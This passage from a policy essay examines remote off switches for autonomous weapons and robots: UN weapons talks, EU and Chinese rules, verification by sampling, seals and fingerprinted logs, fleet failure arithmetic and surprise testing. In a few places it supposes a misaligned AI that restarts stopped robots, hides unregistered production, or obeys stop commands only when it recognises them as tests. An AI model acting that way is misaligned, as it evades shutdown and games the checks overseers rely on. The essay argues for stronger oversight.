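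The experts adopted a weaker report than the June draft. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, compares the two. The experts deleted a duty to review later changes to a weapon's targeting functions, and a rule that only a person may approve significant changes to its targets or mission. They also removed every mention of weapons being predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable, after Russia, India and Israel objected that some of these terms were unclear. For an off switch, the loss of the duty to review later changes matters most, because an update could disable the switch after a weapon had passed its legal review.

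States also argued over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". In the second version, "human" does not clearly apply to "control", so the phrase could allow control by a machine. Pakistan had earlier explained human control as including the ability to halt an attack under way. The final report uses "control and human judgement". According to a UN transcript, Türkiye said it does not read these words as creating new legal standards or requiring constant human control.

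Deciding which machine needs the switch is also difficult. The final report describes an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the combination may change from one attack to the next. If one sensor is switched off, the network might use another. A legal duty would therefore work better if it applied to whatever fires or carries the warhead.

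Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations a year for the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. That month, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

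A clear majority backed Schialer's plan at the convention's review conference in November, but the conference decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft text at two in the morning on 21 November still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they had been removed. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel.

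These talks are therefore unlikely to lead soon to a binding requirement that autonomous weapons have an off switch. States that want such a requirement could write a separate treaty, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but they could not make the largest military powers join.

### Binding rules for civilian robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and applies to new machines sold in the EU, though not to weapons. With a few exceptions, a machine must have at least one emergency stop device, and the stop must work in every operating mode. The device is normally a button on the machine.

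The regulation also requires something much closer to a remote off switch. Where relevant, a mobile machine that works autonomously must let a supervisor remotely receive information from it, stop it, restart it, or send it to a safe position. The supervisor may do these things only while able to see the machine and its surroundings, directly or by camera. This condition is sensible for restarting a machine, but read literally, it would also prevent a supervisor from stopping a hijacked robot whose cameras the hackers had turned off.

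China's industry ministry proposed an ethics standard for humanoid robots on 2 December 2026, one of nine mandatory standards it plans for them. Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. The "one-click off switch" in the headline would turn off the robot's emotional mode but leave the robot running. The public could comment from 3 to 9 December.

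Most licence schemes need each robot to have a tamper-proof identity, although the identity itself cannot stop a robot. A holder who refuses to renew robot 12's licence has to be sure that robot 12 cannot pose as robot 13. A government also needs identities to count its robots. The other planned standards cover cryptography, data recording and management of the whole machine, so the ministry could build on them to add a licence later. Unitree and AGIBOT are helping to draft the ethics standard.

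### Checking a rival's weapons without learning their secrets

A government can order a robot maker in its own country to open the casing and hand over the software, but a rival state's army will not allow the same inspection of its weapons. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, argued that the only way to tell whether an autonomous weapon obeys the law of war is to capture it, take it apart, decompile its software and test it. But one rule in Musandu's own design for a safety switch makes the weapon destroy itself when an enemy captures it, which would protect the weapon's secrets but also destroy the evidence that it had a switch.

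However, inspectors only need to know that a particular part can disable the weapon and that nobody has bypassed that part. They don't need to understand the whole weapon. Arms-control inspectors have worked with similar limits. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, inspectors counted the warheads on missiles while covers hid the warheads' shape.

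A comparable inspection for an off switch could work as follows:

1. The two states agree on the design of a small module that cuts the weapon's firing circuit. The design is public, and both sides' engineers study it.
2. The owner brings 40 finished modules. The inspectors choose 20 to take home and cut open, and the other 20 go into weapons.
3. Technicians fit the modules while covers hide everything except the module and its wires to the firing circuit.
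4. The inspectors seal the joints with clear lacquer full of reflective particles and photograph the pattern, which is practically impossible to copy.
5. Months later they choose weapons at random, compare the seals with the photographs, and watch the owner send a stop command.

Choosing the modules at random makes it risky to bring doctored ones. If 5 of the 40 are doctored, the chance that the inspectors take none of them home is

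$$\frac{20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17 \times 16}{40 \times 39 \times 38 \times 37 \times 36} \approx 2.4\%.$$

A single doctored module would escape half the time, but one unstoppable weapon is seldom worth the scandal of being caught.

The owner signs the test command, which includes a nonce the inspectors have just chosen, without revealing the signing key. Sending the command through a cable also hides the radio frequency that an enemy would want to jam or imitate.

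Inspectors need to test more weapons if even a small amount of cheating would matter. If a fraction $f$ of the weapons have no working switch, the probability that $n$ random tests all miss the problem is about $(1-f)^n$. Thirty tests have a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who has disabled the switch in a tenth of its weapons. If the owner has disabled it in only one in a hundred, a similar chance of detection requires about 300 tests.

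These checks cover only the weapons that the owner declares. Large missiles and uncrewed ships are hard to hide, and states have experience counting such weapons. Small attack drones are easier to hide because dozens fit in a van, and a country can make millions of them a year. Inspectors might find declared drones that lack switches, but they could not show that there were no undeclared drones.

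### Sealed records of human control

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour banning autonomous weapons, suggested that states verify what a weapon has done instead of how it is built. Armed forces would record how a human controlled each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered and who was accountable. The state would keep the record secret but give a treaty organisation a code that could be used to detect any later change to it.

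The code can be a fingerprint of the kind used in digital signatures. Suppose an officer approves an attack at 14:06. The weapon's computer combines the video, the order, the officer's name and a long random number into one file, then calculates the file's fingerprint. The state sends only the fingerprint to the treaty organisation. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint, and the random number prevents a rival from guessing the file's contents and checking whether the fingerprint matches.

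If a rival later accuses the state of letting a machine choose the target, inspectors can ask for the file on that attack and recalculate its fingerprint. If it matches the one deposited at the time, nobody has altered the file since. If the state deposited no fingerprint, it has to explain why, because a crater and wreckage show that an attack took place. Files on all other attacks stay sealed.

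A matching fingerprint shows that a file has not changed since the fingerprint was taken, but not that its contents are true. A computer could approve every target and sign in an officer's name. The state would have to forge operators' records constantly and trust everyone who knew about it. That would deter forgery, though less so in an army that has automated most of its staff, because fewer people would need to know. The timing of approvals would also reveal some forgeries, since an officer could not weigh 300 targets individually in an hour.

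The same method could cover the off switch. A weapon could log each stop command and the moment its motors or fuze responded, and its owner could deposit fingerprints of the logs daily. A rival could then pick a few stops at random and request the logs. At the UN meeting in September, a representative of the University of Nottingham defined traceability similarly, as recording, preserving and reconstructing what a weapon receives, produces and does. The experts later deleted the traceability requirement.

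### When software changes after the inspection

The most serious objection to verification is that an inspection shows only how a weapon worked on the day it was inspected. A drone that obeys stop commands and one that ignores them can have identical hardware and differ only in their software. An army could pass every inspection and then send ten thousand machines a software update overnight that disables the switch.

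One response is to have a protected chip report on the software. When the machine starts, the chip calculates the fingerprint of the software about to run, adds the inspectors' nonce and signs the result. Without seeing the code, the inspectors can tell whether it has changed by comparing this fingerprint with the one from the last inspection. But legitimate updates also change the fingerprint, so each one would require another test, and an army at war may update its drones every few weeks. A rival would also have to trust the chip, and neither side is likely to trust one that the other made.

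The EU's rules for civilian machines rely on records instead. A machine must keep a log of the safety software installed after its sale, and each entry must be available to the authorities for five years. This suits a regulator that can fine a company, but such records would not convince an enemy military.

The better reply is to keep the check out of any file that an update can reach. Then removing it takes mechanics, time and parts. Suppose an army has 10,000 robots with a check in each of 30 motor controllers, and swapping one controller takes ten minutes. Removing all the checks takes

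$$10{,}000 \times 30 \times 10 \text{ minutes} = 50{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

or 25 eight-hour days for 250 mechanics. The army would also need 300,000 controllers without the check, and inspectors who visited every fortnight would probably find the work half finished. Verification of this sort can't promise that a rival will keep its switches. It gives warning, which is also most of what nuclear inspections provide.

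Robots that can repair each other would shorten that warning. If 2,500 of them did the mechanics' work around the clock, the job would take less than a day.

### How many machines keep running

Even without any cheating, a large fleet will include machines that don't stop. Suppose a government orders a million robots to halt, 99 per cent of them have an off switch, and 98 per cent of those respond. The number that stop is

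$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.99 \times 0.98 = 970{,}200,$$

which leaves 29,800 running. Of these, 10,000 never had a switch, and 19,800 have one that failed. That is more than half as many humanoids as the whole world was expected to buy in 2026.

Fitting a switch to every robot would still leave 20,000 running because some switches would fail, and making every fitted switch work would leave 10,000 running because some robots would have no switch. To get below 1,000, the government would need to fit switches to about 99.95 per cent of robots and ensure that about 99.95 per cent of those switches work. That would match the share of mines that the mine protocol allows to remain active after 120 days.

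What the remaining robots can do depends on why they are running. If 29,800 cleaning robots scattered across a continent miss the order because of poor reception, they are harmless. If hackers or a misaligned AI control them, they may be able to restart the others. Suppose each running robot can restart one stopped robot an hour, which is an invented rate. The number running doubles every hour, and after five hours it is

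$$29{,}800 \times 2^5 = 953{,}600.$$

A remote stop gives little protection if one robot can undo it for another, and a few per cent of robots without the switch could cancel the benefit of fitting it to the rest.

### Old machines and home-built ones

New rules seldom apply to machines already sold. In a fast-growing industry, those machines make up a shrinking share of the total. If annual sales triple every year, as humanoid sales roughly did in 2026, the total ever sold also triples. Robots sold before the rule would make up a third of that total after one year, a ninth after two, about 1.2 per cent after four, and less than 1 per cent after five, though all of them might still work.

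A government could speed this up by paying owners to trade in old machines, or by refusing to insure or license them for use in public places. It could set a deadline for military stocks, as the mine protocol did for older mines.

Civilian drones pose a different problem because many buyers want to modify them. In October 2019 seven researchers, including the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, published *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. They disagreed about whether to ban autonomous weapons but agreed on measures to explore. To keep criminals and terrorists from turning civilian robots into weapons, they suggested limits on large-scale sales and three technical measures: geofencing (software that keeps a machine out of certain places), a hard-wired kill switch, and control systems built largely from chips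 that nobody can reprogram.

Geofencing has not been a reliable limit on drones. In January 2025 DJI stopped blocking American customers from flying in restricted zones and began warning them instead. Russian developers have distributed altered software, known as 1001, that removes the flight limits from DJI's drones. Chips that nobody can reprogram would have prevented the alteration, but they would also have prevented DJI from fixing its own software errors. A buyer can also avoid the limits by taking the motors and frame and adding a cheap flight controller that runs open-source software.

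A drone built at home from such parts has no manufacturer that a law could bind. The American Remote ID rule, which makes most drones broadcast their identity and position, already faces this problem. It lets owners of home-built drones buy a small broadcasting module or fly only at approved sites, which works for hobbyists who want to stay out of trouble. Police can also treat a drone that broadcasts nothing as suspicious, but they still need a way to bring it down.

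### Factories that leave the switch out

A factory that deliberately omits the switch is more dangerous than hobbyists because it can make thousands of machines without one. The factory might belong to a state preparing for war, a company saving money, or an AI concealing its plans. Inspectors can catch the company by buying its robots in shops and testing them, but this won't work for a factory that doesn't sell its robots.

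*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an official register that ties every AI system, including drones, robots and autonomous weapons, to a person or company with legal responsibility for it. Organisations would then admit only registered systems. Applied to robots, this could make an unregistered machine nearly worthless to a business, since warehouses, insurers and repair shops would all refuse it. But the paper acknowledges that the framework is limited by participants who operate outside it. An army doesn't need a rival's permission to enter its territory, and a factory that builds robots to build more robots has no customers who could refuse unregistered ones.

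A factory that makes unregistered robots still uses motors, magnets and electricity, so officials would have to compare the parts a company buys with the number of robots it registers. If a factory bought 600,000 joints in a year and registered 10,000 humanoids with 30 joints each, it would have to account for the other 300,000 joints. Employees could also report unregistered production, and rewarding them might cost less than a large inspectorate, but this would stop working once a factory no longer had employees.

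### A test worth believing

A switch that nobody uses may fail without anyone noticing. In November 2011 the United States held the first national test of the system that lets the president address the country in an emergency. Nearly a fifth of the broadcasters and cable companies that reported results had not received the alert.

Announced tests are easy to cheat on. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. The fraud was discovered after engineers at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary roads. A maker could similarly program its robots to obey stop commands only during scheduled tests, and a misaligned AI might work out which commands were tests and obey only those. Tests should therefore use real stop commands, sent at times that neither the maker nor the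 robots can predict.

Testing also has to be limited to some of the robots at a time. For years Netflix has used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down some of its servers at random during working hours, so that engineers build services that can survive the loss. A tester could choose 500 robots at random from a register of a million, with no more than a few at any one site, and try to stop them for an hour. If 10 keep running, the best estimate of the failure rate is 2 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 1 and 3.7 per cent, or between 10,000 and 37,000 of the million robots.

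If stopping a robot for a test costs $1,000, the figure assumed earlier for a wrongful stop, four such tests a year would cost $2 million, or $2 for each registered robot. A maker with several models would need a separate sample for each, because a good average across models can hide a bad one.

This measures only how registered robots respond. To estimate how many have no switch at all, inspectors have to visit streets, farms and warehouses and check the robots they find against the register. If 20 of 2,000 are missing from it, about 1 per cent of the robots in visible use are unregistered. The sample won't include hidden robots.

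The testers should not be paid by the maker or the holder. They should publish each model's failure rate and report the causes separately, because a robot that never received the signal needs a different repair from one that stopped and then fell on someone. Hijackers could use the published results to find the models that are hardest to stop. Security researchers usually reduce this kind of risk by giving a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly, and the testers could do the same. Results for weapons would have to go to a legislature's committee or a treaty organisation instead of the public.

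Stopping some robots without warning would be dangerous, such as one carrying a patient downstairs. But exempting hospitals from tests altogether would leave them unprepared for a real stop, or for an attack that triggers one. American hospitals already have to run their emergency generators under load for at least half an hour every month, and they could test their robots in a similar way. The tester might stop two of a ward's ten lifting robots while extra staff and manual hoists stood ready. Robots in the middle of a lift would finish it first, and a laboratory would use dummies to test what happens when a robot stops mid-lift.

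Each hospital would also need to work out how long it can manage without any robots, and run a drill to check. If a ward can manage for six hours and the supplier takes two days to restart a fleet, the hospital needs more hoists, more trained staff or a faster restart before anyone gives a distant holder the power to stop all its machines. Water companies, food warehouses and care homes would need to do the same. The drills would need to be repeated every year, because staff lose practice at doing the work by hand.
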